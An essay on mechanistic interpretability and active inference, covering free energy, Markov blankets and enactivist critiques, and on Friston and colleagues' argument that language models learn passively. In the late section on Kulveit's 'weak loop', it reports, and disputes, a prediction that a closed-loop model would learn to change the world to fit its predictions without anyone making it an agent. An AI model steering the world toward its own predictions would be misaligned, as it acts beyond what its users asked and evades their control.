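In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott reject the search for mechanisms because they see large models as complex systems, in which huge numbers of components interact weakly and produce behaviour that no small group of them produces alone. Their argument doesn't depend on bodies or environments. They argue that interpretability researchers shouldn't expect to understand a model by following neurons and circuits, just as meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following molecules.

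They also argue that any explanation short enough for a person to grasp must leave something out. A modern model occupies terabytes, while such an explanation may have to fit in a paragraph, or about a kilobyte. If a paragraph could replace the model, nobody would have needed such a large model. The explanation will tend to leave out the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

Hendrycks and Hiscott's comparison with the weather supports a weaker conclusion than the one they draw. Meteorologists ignore molecules because they have found better parts, such as pressure systems and fronts, whose behaviour depends on the molecules only through averages. This is near-decomposability at a larger scale. Features are already larger units than neurons. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, which identifies and alters patterns of activity for traits such as honesty.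 These patterns are often directions in activation space, much like those used in steering. So the dispute is partly about how large the parts should be and whether to trace the connections between them.

The argument about size is sound if the aim is one short explanation of everything a model does. Explaining a single ability is easier. For the curve detectors, a few sentences covered 50,000 parameters. Kästner and Crook similarly reply that patterns recur within a network, which reduces its effective complexity, and that researchers can automate some of the work. Neither point removes Hendrycks and Hiscott's worry about unusual cases, and the "starts with S" item that misses "short" is a small example of one.

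Critics also point out that many earlier methods looked promising and then failed. Some saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter to a decision, hardly changed when researchers replaced the learned weights in layers of the network with random values. In March 2025, Google DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority after they did worse than a linear probe, a simple baseline, at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Because a linear probe also reads a direction in the network's activations, this result is strong evidence against sparse autoencoders as a way of finding features, but very little evidence against the idea that the network has features.

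## How active inference ties an agent's model to its environment

People who use sparse autoencoders or attribution graphs to study a network's knowledge of the world assume that this knowledge is inside the network. Active inference, Karl Friston's account of perception and action, makes that assumption less certain. In this theory, every agent has a model of what causes its observations. Supporters of the theory use the same mathematics but disagree about whether the brain contains this model or whether the model consists in the way the whole agent lives in its environment.

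### Free energy

A *generative model* is a joint probability distribution over observations and their hidden causes. For an animal that has to stay warm and has a single temperature sensor, the observation o is the sensor's reading, and the hidden cause s is whether the animal is warm or cold. If the model gives the animal a 0.9 probability of being warm, and the sensor is right 80 per cent of the time, the probability that the animal is warm and the sensor reads "cold" is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The probabilities of the other three combinations are calculated the same way.

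| | Animal is warm | Animal is cold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor reads "warm" | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.74 |
| Sensor reads "cold" | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.26 |

*Surprise* is a technical term for how improbable an observation o is under the model, measured as −ln p(o). The animal need not feel anything. If the sensor reads "cold", the surprise is −ln 0.26 = 1.347.

Calculating surprise means adding up the probabilities of all the hidden causes that could have produced the reading. The animal has only two to add, but thirty yes-or-no causes would have more than a billion combinations. Friston's theory therefore uses a substitute that is easier to calculate. The animal has a second distribution, q(s), which is its current best guess about the hidden cause. This is the *recognition density*. Free energy compares the guess with the generative model:

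F = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(o,s)],

where E_q is an average weighted by q.

The connection with surprise takes one step, which appears in the derivation by Ramstead, Kirchhoff and Friston (2019), in *A tale of two densities*. The joint probability p(o,s) equals p(s|o) × p(o), so

F = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(s|o)] − ln p(o).

The last term is the surprise. The term before it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the guess is from the true posterior p(s|o), the probabilities that Bayes' theorem assigns to the causes given the reading. This divergence is zero if the two distributions match and positive otherwise, so free energy is never less than surprise.

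Suppose the animal ignores the "cold" reading and goes on giving 0.9 to being warm. Its free energy is

F = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.18) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.08) = 1.471.

The true posterior probability of being warm is 0.18/0.26, or about 0.69. If the animal changes its guess to 0.69, the divergence disappears and free energy falls to 1.347. Changing the guess again cannot lower free energy further, because only surprise remains. But if the animal moves into the sun and its sensor then reads "warm", the surprise is −ln 0.74 = 0.301, and free energy falls to that value once the animal updates its guess to the new posterior.

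Bruineberg, Kiverstein and Rietveld (2016), in *The anticipating brain is not a scientist*, emphasize that perception only closes the gap between free energy and surprise, and that reducing surprise itself takes action. Their example is a person with a body temperature of 39.8 °C, who would not survive for long by merely coming to expect that temperature but might survive by going to the doctor.

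If the animal's model stopped expecting warmth and gave being warm a probability of only 0.1, a "cold" reading would have a probability of 0.74 and a surprise of 0.301, the same surprise the animal reached by walking into the sun. The animal could then freeze to death with very low free energy. Bruineberg, Kiverstein and Rietveld therefore define the surprise that matters relative to the conditions in which a particular kind of body can survive, not relative to whatever the animal predicts.

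According to the "dark room" objection, an agent that tries to avoid surprise should shut itself in a dark room where nothing happens. Supporters of active inference reply that an animal that expects to eat would find the room more surprising as the hours went by. This reply works, but it means that the animal's expectations explain most of its behaviour. Minimising free energy doesn't by itself explain why an animal seeks warmth or food.

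### Choosing between possible futures

Free energy depends on an observation that has already happened, so it can't be used directly to compare plans. For this, Friston and his colleagues use *expected free energy*, which Parr, Pezzulo and colleagues (2025), in *Five Fristonian Formulae*, describe as an additional step beyond the basic principle. For a course of action π, one way to write it is

G(π) = −E[ln p*(o)] − E[D(q(s|o,π) ‖ q(s|π))],

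where the averages run over the observations the agent expects if it follows π. In the first term, p* describes which observations the agent prefers, so the term is large if the plan will probably lead to unwelcome ones. In the second, D is the divergence from before, here between the agent's guess after an observation and its guess beforehand. It measures how much the agent expects to learn. The agent favours the plan with the lowest G, so it seeks both its goals and information.

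Suppose the animal prefers "warm" readings, with p* equal to 0.9 for "warm" and 0.1 for "cold". It can go to a ledge, where it knows the sensor will read "warm" 70 per cent of the time and that it will learn nothing. Or it can go to a rock that is equally likely to be in sun or shade, where the reading will reveal which.

| Option | Expected cost of readings | Expected information | G |
|---|---|---|---|
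| Ledge | 0.765 | 0 | 0.765 |
| Rock | 1.204 | 0.693 | 0.511 |

The animal goes to the rock, although it is less likely to be warm there than on the ledge. If the rock turns out to be in the shade, there is nothing more to learn from it, its G rises to 2.303, and the ledge becomes the better choice.

These totals also divide into *risk*, the distance between the readings the agent expects and those it prefers, and *ambiguity*, how uncertain the readings would be even if the agent knew the hidden cause. The rock's score of 0.511 is all risk. The ledge has a risk of 0.154 but an ambiguity of 0.611, because its readings vary for no reason the animal could discover.

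Active inference represents preferences as probabilities, so in a sense an animal wants to be warm by expecting to be warm. Some philosophers object that this blurs the difference between belief and desire, and defenders reply that it explains desire in a new way. The blurring is strongest for movement. Parr and colleagues describe how the theory replaces motor commands with predictions about what the body will sense, which reflexes then make true. If someone found a direction for "arm raised" in such an agent, a probe alone might not show whether it tracked the arm's position or was about to cause it.

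### Where the agent ends

Saying that an agent models its surroundings requires saying where the agent ends. Friston does this with a *Markov blanket*, an idea that the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced in 1988 for probabilistic networks. Bruineberg, Kiverstein and Rietveld illustrate the idea with a row of dominoes. Someone who knows whether the fourth domino has fallen learns nothing more about the fifth by finding out whether the third has fallen.

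In a larger network, the blanket of a variable consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and any other direct causes of those effects. To see why the last group is included, suppose that either movement in a house or a power surge can set off its burglar alarm. Surges and movement are independent, but if the alarm is ringing, learning that there was a surge makes movement less likely. Anyone estimating whether something moved therefore needs to know about both the alarm and the surge, so both belong to the blanket of "movement".

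Friston divides an agent's blanket into sensory states, which the agent's internal states do not directly affect, and active states, which the external world does not directly affect. For the animal, the sensor's reading is a sensory state, and the contraction of its leg muscles is an active one. Given the blanket, inside and outside are independent:

p(inside, outside | blanket) = p(inside | blanket) × p(outside | blanket).

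The agent is still connected to its environment in a loop. The sun affects the sensor, the sensor affects the brain, the brain moves the muscles, and the muscles change how much sun the animal gets. The blanket is the part of this loop that every influence between the agent and its environment has to pass through.

According to Friston's free energy principle, any system that maintains a Markov blanket over time behaves as if its internal and active states were reducing free energy. One can then treat the internal states as encoding a recognition density about external states. Parr and colleagues apply the principle to organelles, organs, whole organisms and societies.

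Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* that work on active inference often treats the Markov blanket, a modelling tool, as a real thing. They compare Pearl's blankets to the contour lines on a map, which help people read it but do not exist on the hillside. They say that Friston and many of his followers treat blankets more like rivers, as boundaries that a cell or a person really has.

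Their best example is the knee-jerk reflex. Both a doctor's hammer and a command from the patient's brain can activate the spinal neurons that move the patient's leg. In a simple network, the hammer and the command are two causes of the same effect, just like the power surge and the movement. The hammer therefore belongs to the blanket of the patient's motor command, which makes it one of the patient's sensory states. Adding the tendon to the network, between the hammer and the neurons, would avoid this. But that moves the boundary by making the diagram more detailed, while the patient stays the same. An even more detailed diagram could put the boundary at the nearest synapse.

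Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues also criticise the 2013 simulation that made blankets popular in this literature. Friston simulated particles that moved through a fluid and affected one another at short range. He selected the eight most densely connected particles as internal states and identified their blanket, which surrounded them like a cell membrane. The critics object that choosing eight was largely arbitrary and that the analysis counted electrochemical influences but ignored mechanical ones. The membrane-like arrangement is also unsurprising, because if particles affect only their neighbours, the blanket of almost any cluster will be the particles around it.

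The critique drew several replies. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, prefer a continuum between useful fictions and real boundaries to a sharp division. That seems right for a cell, whose membrane is a physical boundary however the cell is modelled, but the evidence for that boundary is the membrane itself, and the statistics add little. Wiese (2022), in *Does the metaphysical dog wag its formal tail?*, denies that philosophical arguments from the free energy principle essentially depend on Markov blankets. If so, the critique is accurate but applies to fewer arguments than it seems to.

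Philosophers have used Markov blankets both to confine the mind to the brain and to extend it beyond the skin. *There is no “inference within a model”*, another reply to the critique, argues that neither Pearl's version nor Friston's is suited to settling that debate. The knee-jerk example supports this. Someone who wants to know whether a notebook or a ball is part of a person's cognition has to decide which variables to include before looking for a blanket, and much of the disagreement is about that decision.

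### A model in the head

The philosopher Jakob Hohwy gives the theory its most brain-centred reading. In his view, the brain has access only to its own signals, so it must infer their causes, much as a scientist tests hypotheses against data. It predicts sensory input and uses the errors to improve its hypotheses. Bruineberg, Kiverstein and Rietveld quote his conclusion that the mind is "inferentially secluded from the world". Supporters of this reading often compare the generative model to a map inside the brain whose structure resembles the causal structure of the surroundings.

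A feature-based account fits Hohwy's reading well. If that reading is right, an investigator should find states for hidden causes such as "cold", states for predicted readings and states for errors. The connections among these states should resemble the way causes produce observations in the world. A list of the agent's features would have to include these connections, but not things outside the agent, such as the sun.

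Bruineberg, Kiverstein and Rietveld think that comparing the brain to a scientist misdescribes what brains are for. An honest scientist who tripped at the top of a staircase would predict a broken neck and count the injury as a successful prediction. A brain has to treat that outcome as unlikely and act to make it so. They write that if the brain is a scientist, it is "a crooked and fraudulent scientist", committed in advance to the theory that it will stay alive.

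This is a good point about the purpose of inference, but it doesn't show that the brain makes no inferences. The animal with the sensor was biased from the start, since it assigned a probability of 0.9 to being warm, and it still used Bayes' theorem. A brain could likewise contain a map that serves survival instead of accuracy. Hohwy also accepts that perceiving danger is useless without action.

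Their other argument, which goes further, starts from an observation Christiaan Huygens made in the seventeenth century: two pendulum clocks hanging from the same beam fell into step. The clocks affect each other only through tiny movements of the beam, so the beam is their Markov blanket. One clock comes to carry information about the other, and in Friston's terms it "infers" the other's hidden state. But the physics of the beam explains everything that happens, and because the arrangement is symmetrical, either clock could be the agent and the other its environment.

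The clocks show that a system can meet the formal conditions for inference without containing hypotheses about anything, but they don't show that brains are like clocks. A clock can't prepare for another clock that isn't there yet, whereas an animal can look for shade before it overheats. Bruineberg, Kiverstein and Rietveld leave open whether explaining such abilities requires representations, but they suspect that skills and a rich environment will explain more than most people expect.

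Embodied accounts of active inference describe an agent's internal states as readiness to act rather than as a map of the environment. A blanket attracts someone who is cold but not someone who is warm, because they are prepared to respond differently. If this is right, a feature that looks like "blanket present" might be closer to "blanket worth reaching for". An investigator could test this by varying how cold the agent is while keeping the blanket in view. A positive result would change the labels on a list of features, but it wouldn't show that such a list is impossible.

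### A model in what the agent does

Ramstead, Kirchhoff and Friston disagree with Hohwy's reading in a different way. They accept that an organism's internal states encode something, but say that this is only the recognition density q, the current best guess, and not the generative model p(o,s). In their view, the organism *enacts* the generative model, meaning that its behaviour brings about the pattern of states and observations that the model describes.

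The animal with the sensor might have a single internal quantity that starts at 0.9, drops to 0.69 if the sensor reads "cold" and rises to 0.97 if it reads "warm". That quantity encodes q, but the animal doesn't contain the four joint probabilities in the table. It needn't contain the expectation of being warm either, because an animal that heads for the sun when cold and for shade when hot will make that expectation come true.

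Ramstead and colleagues argue that people who call the generative model an internal representation confuse two distributions. They accept that internal states may resemble the surroundings in ways the organism exploits, which is most of what defenders of internal maps argued for. They deny only that these states are the generative model. In their view, the model controls action by specifying what ought to happen, given the kind of creature the organism is.

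A complete list of features could therefore describe everything the agent currently takes to be the case and still omit its model of how the world works. Part of that model is easy to recover from the rule by which the agent's guess changes. Anyone who knows that the animal's guess is its probability of being warm, and that it starts at 0.9 and moves to 0.69 or 0.97, can calculate that its sensor is right 80 per cent of the time. In a neural network, the rule depends on the connections, which attribution graphs are meant to trace.

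The part that depends on the body and habitat is harder to recover from the brain alone. Whether heading for the sun keeps an animal warm depends on its legs, its fur and the local climate. An investigator who had only the animal's brain could find the rule "move towards light when cold" but not tell how often it succeeds.

Planning poses a problem for the enactive reading. To choose between the ledge and the rock, the animal had to compare outcomes that hadn't happened, using its preferences and its knowledge of what it would sense in each place. With different preferences it might have chosen differently, so something inside it would have to be different too. Ramstead and colleagues say the generative model has its effect by shaping how the organism selects actions. It is hard to see how the model could do this in a planning animal unless the animal encoded at least some of the model.

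In a computer simulation of active inference, the programmer specifies one table for how hidden states produce observations, another for how actions change those states, and a third for the agent's preferences. The program stores all three, so the generative model is inside the simulated agent. Whether an animal stores anything comparable cannot be determined from the equations and is a question for neuroscience.

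### What "as if" means

Friston often writes that organisms behave "as if" they were making inferences. He explains what he means by this in *The Physics of 'As If'*, a comment on the philosopher Michael Kirchhoff's 2025 book *The Idealized Mind*. Kirchhoff argues that describing the brain as carrying out probabilistic inference requires idealising it. Friston begins his reply with the joke about a physicist who solves a dairy farmer's problem, but only for spherical cows in a vacuum.

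Friston partly agrees with Kirchhoff. He says "model" refers only to a generative model, a probability distribution over observations and their causes. He says "as if" means "a mathematical equivalence that lends itself to multiple interpretations", so the changing activity of neurons can be read as inference under such a model. But he doesn't think this reading has to be an approximation. He argues that, for an astronomer, the moon moves exactly as a sphere with only a position and a velocity would, and its craters matter only to someone who wants to land there. Similarly, a description of the brain as making inferences can be exact at a suitable scale, which he takes to be that of whole populations of neurons.

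Friston's explanation makes the theory easier to defend but less informative about a brain's parts. An exact description at one scale can leave almost everything open at another. Populations of neurons could behave as if they were inferring the temperature whether or not a direction in their activity stands for "cold". Friston also notes that further simplifying assumptions turn the general scheme into predictive coding, the theory of predictions and errors that Hohwy relies on. Evidence for separate prediction and error signals would therefore support predictive coding, but their absence wouldn't refute the free energy principle.

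Watt's steam governor shows how little an "as if" description may reveal about the insides of a system. Baltieri and colleagues gave it a generative model in which the arm angle θ equals a hidden quantity x plus noise, and x returns to a preferred angle θ₀ at a rate α. Apart from a constant, the free energy is then approximately

F ≈ ½[π₁(θ − μ)² + π₂(μ′ + α(μ − θ₀))²].

Here μ is the governor's estimate of x, μ′ is the estimated rate of change, and π₁ and π₂ are precisions, which say how much weight each error gets. If α is very large, μ settles almost at once on θ₀. The governor can then reduce free energy only by acting to bring the real angle closer to θ₀. With suitable constants, this gives

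Δω′ = −(k/I) sin θ₀ Δθ,

where Δω and Δθ are small departures from the normal speed and angle, I is the flywheel's moment of inertia, and k relates the angle to the force of the steam. This is the standard equation for how the engine's speed changes near equilibrium.

Baltieri and colleagues chose the constants to be suitable. They set the precision π₁ equal to k/I, so a heavier flywheel lowers the precision of the governor's reading. They point out that one could equally well treat the engine as the agent and the governor as its environment. In their view, looking for the generative model inside the governor would be a category mistake, because the model's uncertainties belong to the observer. They compare it to explaining Coulomb's law by saying that an electron calculates its distance from another electron and then applies the right force.

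The governor fits neither reading of active inference well. Hohwy's reading calls for an internal map, and the governor has none. Ramstead and colleagues would expect internal states to encode the recognition density, but the estimate μ has settled on a constant and dropped out of the final equation, so nothing in the governor has to vary with it.

Other researchers have applied the same mathematics to the Earth's climate and to chemical reactions that enzymes speed up. Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues conclude that minimising free energy can't distinguish living or thinking things from others unless planets and steam governors also count as living or thinking.

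That conclusion still allows a more modest use of the theory. A neuroscientist can propose several generative models that an animal might be using, work out what each predicts about its choices or brain activity, and compare the predictions with data. If the animal went to the uncertain rock only when it could learn something there, that would favour a model with an information-seeking term. Because the predictions can turn out wrong, their successes have some value. But a good fit to behaviour is not evidence that a particular internal state encodes a particular part of the model. To get that evidence, researchers have to intervene on the state, as they do with features in artificial networks.

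### Staying alive and staying the same

Friston has presented the free energy principle as an account of autopoiesis, and some of his colleagues say it absorbs enactivism. Ezequiel Di Paolo, Evan Thompson and Randall Beer reject this. Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues cite them among the critics who deny that the principle can unify theories of life and mind.

One enactivist objection is that finding a Markov blanket around a cell doesn't capture what enactivists mean by saying that the cell distinguishes itself from its surroundings. An autopoietic system such as a cell produces its own boundary, whereas a Markov blanket is only a pattern of statistical independence, which a system can have without producing anything. For example, the beam between Huygens's clocks is a Markov blanket, but the clocks didn't produce it.

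Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer's deeper objection is that the standard derivations of the free energy principle assume a system settles into a steady state, in which the probability of finding it in each of its possible conditions no longer changes. This describes body temperature over a week reasonably well, but it is a poor description of a tadpole, which loses its gills and tail and starts to live on land. Enactivists think an organism's needs, its abilities and even which surroundings matter to it keep changing over its history. A defender could reply that the steady state holds only for a while, or that what stays constant is a typical course of development. Di Paolo and his colleagues argue that nobody has yet shown how the principle accounts for this kind of change, though they don't claim to have proved that such extensions must fail.

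The philosopher Kathryn Nave makes a related case in her 2025 book *A Drive to Survive*. Penguin Random House's website describes her target as the idea that a living system survives by consistently showing the same "most likely" pattern of activity. According to MIT Learn's 2026 summary, she argues that the theory treats organisms as complex systems that feedback keeps stable, when they are inherently unstable.

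A thermostat keeps a room at a steady temperature, but its own parts last for years without any help from the heating. A cell has no such stable machinery, because its parts decay and it has to keep replacing them. In The Transmitter's interview *Is our intelligence rooted in how living organisms are organized?*, Nave looks for an alternative in *constraint closure*. A constraint channels a process. For example, a membrane keeps molecules together, and an enzyme speeds up one reaction and not another. Constraints are closed if each one depends on processes that others in the same system make possible. In a cell, enzymes help to build the membrane, and the membrane keeps the enzymes close enough together to work.

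Constraint closure explains why a cell has something to lose. Low surprise doesn't explain this, since a pebble can also stay in its most probable states for a long time. But constraint closure doesn't explain how the cell detects a threat or chooses a response. Active inference's equations for recognition and planning at least offer a way to describe these abilities, and researchers can use them without accepting that free energy explains what it is to be alive.

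## What Friston and colleagues say about language models and AI agents

Friston and several colleagues have used active inference to describe what large language models lack. They accept that language models resemble brains in using a generative model to predict what comes next, but think the two differ in how they acquire this generative model and what they use it for.

### The case against passive learning

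Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues, in *Generating meaning* (2024), gave the argument that the group's later papers develop. Friston is one of the five authors, along with the neuroscientist Paul Cisek and the philosopher Andy Clark. The argument has five steps:

1. A living thing uses its generative model to control the interactions with the world that keep it alive.
2. The model therefore has to predict what the organism will sense as a result of its own actions.
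3. Each action tests the model, because the expected result may fail to appear.
4. Constant testing of this kind anchors the model to the body and the world, and genuine understanding depends on that anchoring.
5. Generative AI learns from data that it did not act to obtain, so its models lack the anchoring.

Few people would dispute the first three steps as a description of animals. The fourth is a strong claim because it makes action "essential to the development of genuine understanding" rather than just useful. The fifth depends on how developers train AI systems, and their methods have changed since 2024.

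Pezzulo, Parr and Friston (2025), in *Shared worlds, shared minds*, extend the argument to robots and other systems that act. They describe three ways to build such systems: continuing to train them on large collections of human-made data, letting them learn by acting on their surroundings, or letting them learn by acting together with people. They concede that action may prove unnecessary if the data are varied enough. Their main worry is that a system that learns only from human-made data can't get beyond what people already know and express.

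The order of learning also matters to this group. Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, discuss the request "pass me the cup, but be careful as it is fragile". A child has usually handled things that break before learning the word "fragile", whereas many robot developers start with a language model and add vision and movement later.

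In *Karl's Corner* (2025), an interview on the website of VERSES, the AI company he works with, Friston says that language models can predict what will happen next but have no control over it. To be an agent, he says, a language model would have to choose whom to listen to and "actually issue the prompts".

### What acting can teach

Acting can reveal causes that watching can't. Suppose a panel has a red light and a green light that are always either both on or both off. The red light might control the green one, the green light might control the red one, or a hidden switch might control both. Someone who only watches can't tell which, however long they watch. But if they force the red light on while both are off, the green light will come on if the red one controls it, and stay off otherwise.

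Text complicates the example because people write about their own experiments. A model that reads "I turned on the red light and the green one followed" has learned the result of an intervention it never made. But while it only reads, it can't try an experiment that nobody has described.

The classic evidence that action matters for learning comes from an experiment with ten pairs of kittens, which the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein reported in 1963. They had kept most of the pairs in the dark from birth. Each pair spent three hours a day in a lit cylinder with striped walls, where one kitten walked around in a harness while the other rode in a basket. A bar linked the two, so the kitten in the basket moved as the other did and saw nearly the same things, but its own steps did not affect what it saw.

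Held and Hein then let each kitten step down from a platform onto glass, with a surface close beneath the glass on one side and a deep drop on the other. The walkers always chose the shallow side, while the passengers chose the deep side about half the time. The passengers also failed to stretch out their paws when someone lowered them towards a table.

But the passengers could follow a moving object with their eyes, and after two days of walking freely in the light they passed the tests they had failed. They seem to have struggled mainly with using vision to guide movement. Another explanation is that the walkers simply paid more attention to what they saw. In 1988, Richard Walk and colleagues argued that attention could take the place of self-produced movement in such experiments.

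Software agents face a similar problem if they learn only from records of an expert's work, because those records leave out the situations that a beginner's mistakes create. Suppose an agent has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong at each step and never recovers from its first mistake. In a task of 100 steps, it will take about 37 wrong steps on average, compared with one for an agent that recovers at once from each mistake. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed this effect in 2010, and it is a good reason to let agents practise. But the reason concerns only competence, and a large enough collection of other agents' mistakes and recoveries might serve the same purpose.

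### Neurons that played Pong

Friston also helped run an experiment that used living cells to test the importance of action. For *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (2022), Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues grew human and mouse neurons on chips and connected them to a version of the video game Pong. Eight electrodes stimulated the cells, and the location and rate of the stimulation indicated the ball's position. The cells' activity in other regions moved the paddle up or down.

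The electrodes gave the whole culture a brief, regular burst after a hit and four seconds of unpredictable stimulation after a miss. If neurons act to reduce free energy, they should learn to avoid whatever leads to unpredictable input, and so learn to hit the ball without any other reward.

The researchers compared the first 5 minutes of play with the next 15 in 399 sessions. In 239 of these, neurons that received information about the ball controlled the paddle. In the rest, the paddle's movements came from chips without cells, from cultures that received no information about the ball, or from random noise in a simulation. Rallies became longer only when neurons received information about the ball. The cultures of human neurons played worse than the chips without cells at first, but better by the end.

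A further 486 sessions varied the feedback.

| Condition | What followed a miss | Did rallies lengthen during play? |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulus | Unpredictable stimulation, then a new serve | Yes |
| Silent | A pause without stimulation, then a new serve | No significant change |
| No feedback | The ball bounced and play went on | No significant change |

Kagan and colleagues conclude that learning requires a closed loop, not just information about the ball. Results from the silent condition suggest that a closed loop is not enough on its own. In that condition, a miss changed what the cultures received next, and they outperformed the cultures without feedback in the later period, but they did not improve significantly during play.

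The silent cultures also raise a difficulty for the theory. The researchers measured how disordered the neurons' activity became after feedback, as a proxy for surprise. Activity was more disordered after silence than after the unpredictable stimulation, although the silent cultures learned less. The researchers caution that disorder inside a culture need not match the unpredictability of its input. None of the three conditions reproduced the kitten experiment, which would require giving one culture the stimulation produced by another culture's play.

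Most of the public dispute was about the word "sentience". Thirty scientists signed *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), which objects to the claim that the neurons displayed intelligent and sentient behaviour. The neuroscientist Tara Spires-Jones had told the Science Media Centre that the cultures' circuit responses were "simple" but scientifically important.

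Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023), in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*, replied that they had defined sentience as responsiveness to sensory impressions and had meant to deflate the term. They also admitted leaving out some earlier work their critics had named. Anil Seth avoids the word in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, partly because some people use it for mere responsiveness and others for experience that feels good or bad. The comparison between feedback conditions doesn't depend on the word, and it isn't evidence that the neurons experienced anything.

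### What animals inherit and what models read

Animals don't build their models entirely from their own actions. Grid cells, which help mammals keep track of where they are, fire in a regular pattern of places as an animal moves. Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues say that some of this organisation exists before the animal explores anything, and that movement then aligns it with the surroundings.

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is a starker example. Researchers recorded 109 of its neurons while holding the worm still, and found patterns that corresponded to seven kinds of movement, such as reversing and turning. The patterns occurred without any movement, but the researchers could match them to movements only because they had compared neural activity with movement in freely crawling worms.

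These cases weaken the contrast with language models. One could compare training on text to an animal's inherited organisation, and later practice to the movement that aligns it. A defender of the argument from action would reply that evolution also tested the animal's ancestors by the results of their actions. But human writing has also been tested by action to some extent, since many writers had acted on the things they described.

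Measurements of what models learn from text support both sides. As described earlier, probes can recover the locations of cities from a language model's activations, so text carries a good deal of spatial information. In 2025, Qihui Xu and colleagues compared models' ratings of about 4,400 words with people's. The ratings agreed most on qualities unrelated to the senses or movement, less on sensory qualities, and least on how people use parts of their bodies to interact with what a word refers to.

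The argument from action predicts that order. But models that had also learned from images came closer to people on visual qualities, and learning from a collection of images is as passive as learning from text. The study also compared the models' ratings with people's, and a model might know how a cup behaves without rating "cup" as people do. Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues themselves say it is unclear whether passive training will reach a fundamental limit. They add that active and passive learners may arrive at similar representations of some subjects, including space.

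### Kulveit's weak loop

In *Predictive Minds*, Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) responded to the 2024 paper, which was already online, by applying active inference to language models themselves. They describe training on text as a strange form of perception. A person in the same position would only overhear conversations, and every few minutes these would switch to other speakers in other years. Someone who heard a woman draw her sword and threaten heretics would not know whether this was history, fantasy or a video game. Kulveit and colleagues think this lack of context explains some of the false statements that models present as fact.

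They also regard a model's outputs as actions. People follow a chatbot's plans, programs use its output, and some of what it writes ends up on websites that later models learn from. A language model has no tangible body, but it is physically situated because it affects the world and the world affects it. In Filan's interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Kulveit says that models lack a fast loop between action and perception. When he moves his hand, what he sees changes at once, whereas the effects of a model's words seldom reached its training, and then only after a long delay.

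Kulveit and colleagues expected developers to tighten the loop in three ways. Later models might learn from earlier models' published text, companies might train models on their conversations with users, or a model might update itself continuously as it works. They predicted that tighter loops would make models more aware of themselves. They compared this to someone watching dozens of security cameras who can most easily find out which person on the screens is him by waving.

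Alec Tschantz, who has worked with Friston, commented online that the loop is already closed in a sense, because a language model both reads from and writes to its context window, which holds the text so far. The environment is whatever else writes there, such as a person who replies.

Kulveit and colleagues are less convincing when they predict that a model with a closed loop would learn to change the world to fit its predictions, even if nobody tried to make it an agent. Ordinary training on text adjusts a model to predict each passage, but doesn't reward it for having earlier written something that made the passage easier to predict. To teach it to do that, developers would need a training method that rewards the model for the consequences of what it writes.

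### What remains of the charge

Reinforcement learning is such a method, and developers now use it widely. For example, a model tries to fix a program, runs the tests and receives a reward if they pass. Training then makes the successful steps more likely. The resulting agents can work for hours and can finish longer tasks without help than they used to.

"Passive" covers several different charges, and they don't all apply to these agents.

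| Charge | Model trained only to predict text | Model trained by reinforcement that uses tools |
|---|---|---|
| Other people choose what it learns from | True | Partly true, since developers choose the tasks but its own attempts supply data |
| Its outputs do not change its later inputs | True in training | False |
| It does not learn from the results of its actions | True | False in training, but its weights usually stay fixed in use |
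| It has no needs of its own | True | True |

An agent that opens a file, edits it and reads the resulting error message is in a closed loop with a small part of the world. It also meets much of Friston's demand about prompts, because it chooses which command to run and therefore what it reads next, although a person still sets the overall task.

Such an agent is not coupled to its surroundings in the strict sense, because the two don't influence each other continuously. The files may change while it computes, and it often waits while a program runs. These gaps would matter for catching a ball, but they can't disqualify the agent by the standards of active inference, because many of Friston's own simulated agents also sense and act in separate steps. The lack of a physical body can't disqualify it either, since Pezzulo, Parr and Friston allow that a digital sports coach could learn interactively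 by finding out which advice improves athletes' results.

A stronger objection is that a language model's weights stay fixed after training. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* observes that researchers in this tradition usually assume one continuous loop of predicting, learning and acting, with no separate training period. An agent with fixed weights can still use what happened an hour ago, because the record is in its context. But without some other form of memory, it will start the next task with no record of those events.

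Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2025) also argue, in *Active inference and artificial reasoning*, that "one cannot learn to be curious." How much information an agent can expect from an action changes as the agent learns, so they infer that no fixed rule from observations to actions can capture it.

Suppose a prize worth 10 is behind one of two doors, and it costs 1 to look through a window that shows which one. Guessing earns 5 on average, while looking first earns 9. A second look would cost another 1 and reveal nothing new. An agent that responded only to the doors in front of it could not tell whether it had already looked. But a language model's context includes its earlier steps, so reinforcement can train it to follow the fixed rule "look unless you have looked before".

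The argument therefore fails for agents that keep a record, but it does point to a real difference in motive. An agent trained only on the prize learns to look because looking helps it get the prize, whereas an active inference agent places some value on information even when there is no prize.

### Whose goals?

Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, ask what it would take for an artificial agent to have values, needs and goals of its own. They distinguish "mere" active inference, which describes even a pair of swinging pendulums, from an adaptive kind in which a system selects actions by their expected free energy. They illustrate the adaptive kind with a simulated bacterium that learned to swim towards food.

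They propose that a robot without a metabolism could still have something to preserve if it developed patterns of sensing and moving that sustain one another, as habits do. *The Problem of Meaning* suggests that minimising expected free energy could serve as the agent's own standard of success. It also raises the objection that such an agent might only model autonomy without having it, just as a model of intelligence may lack intelligence.

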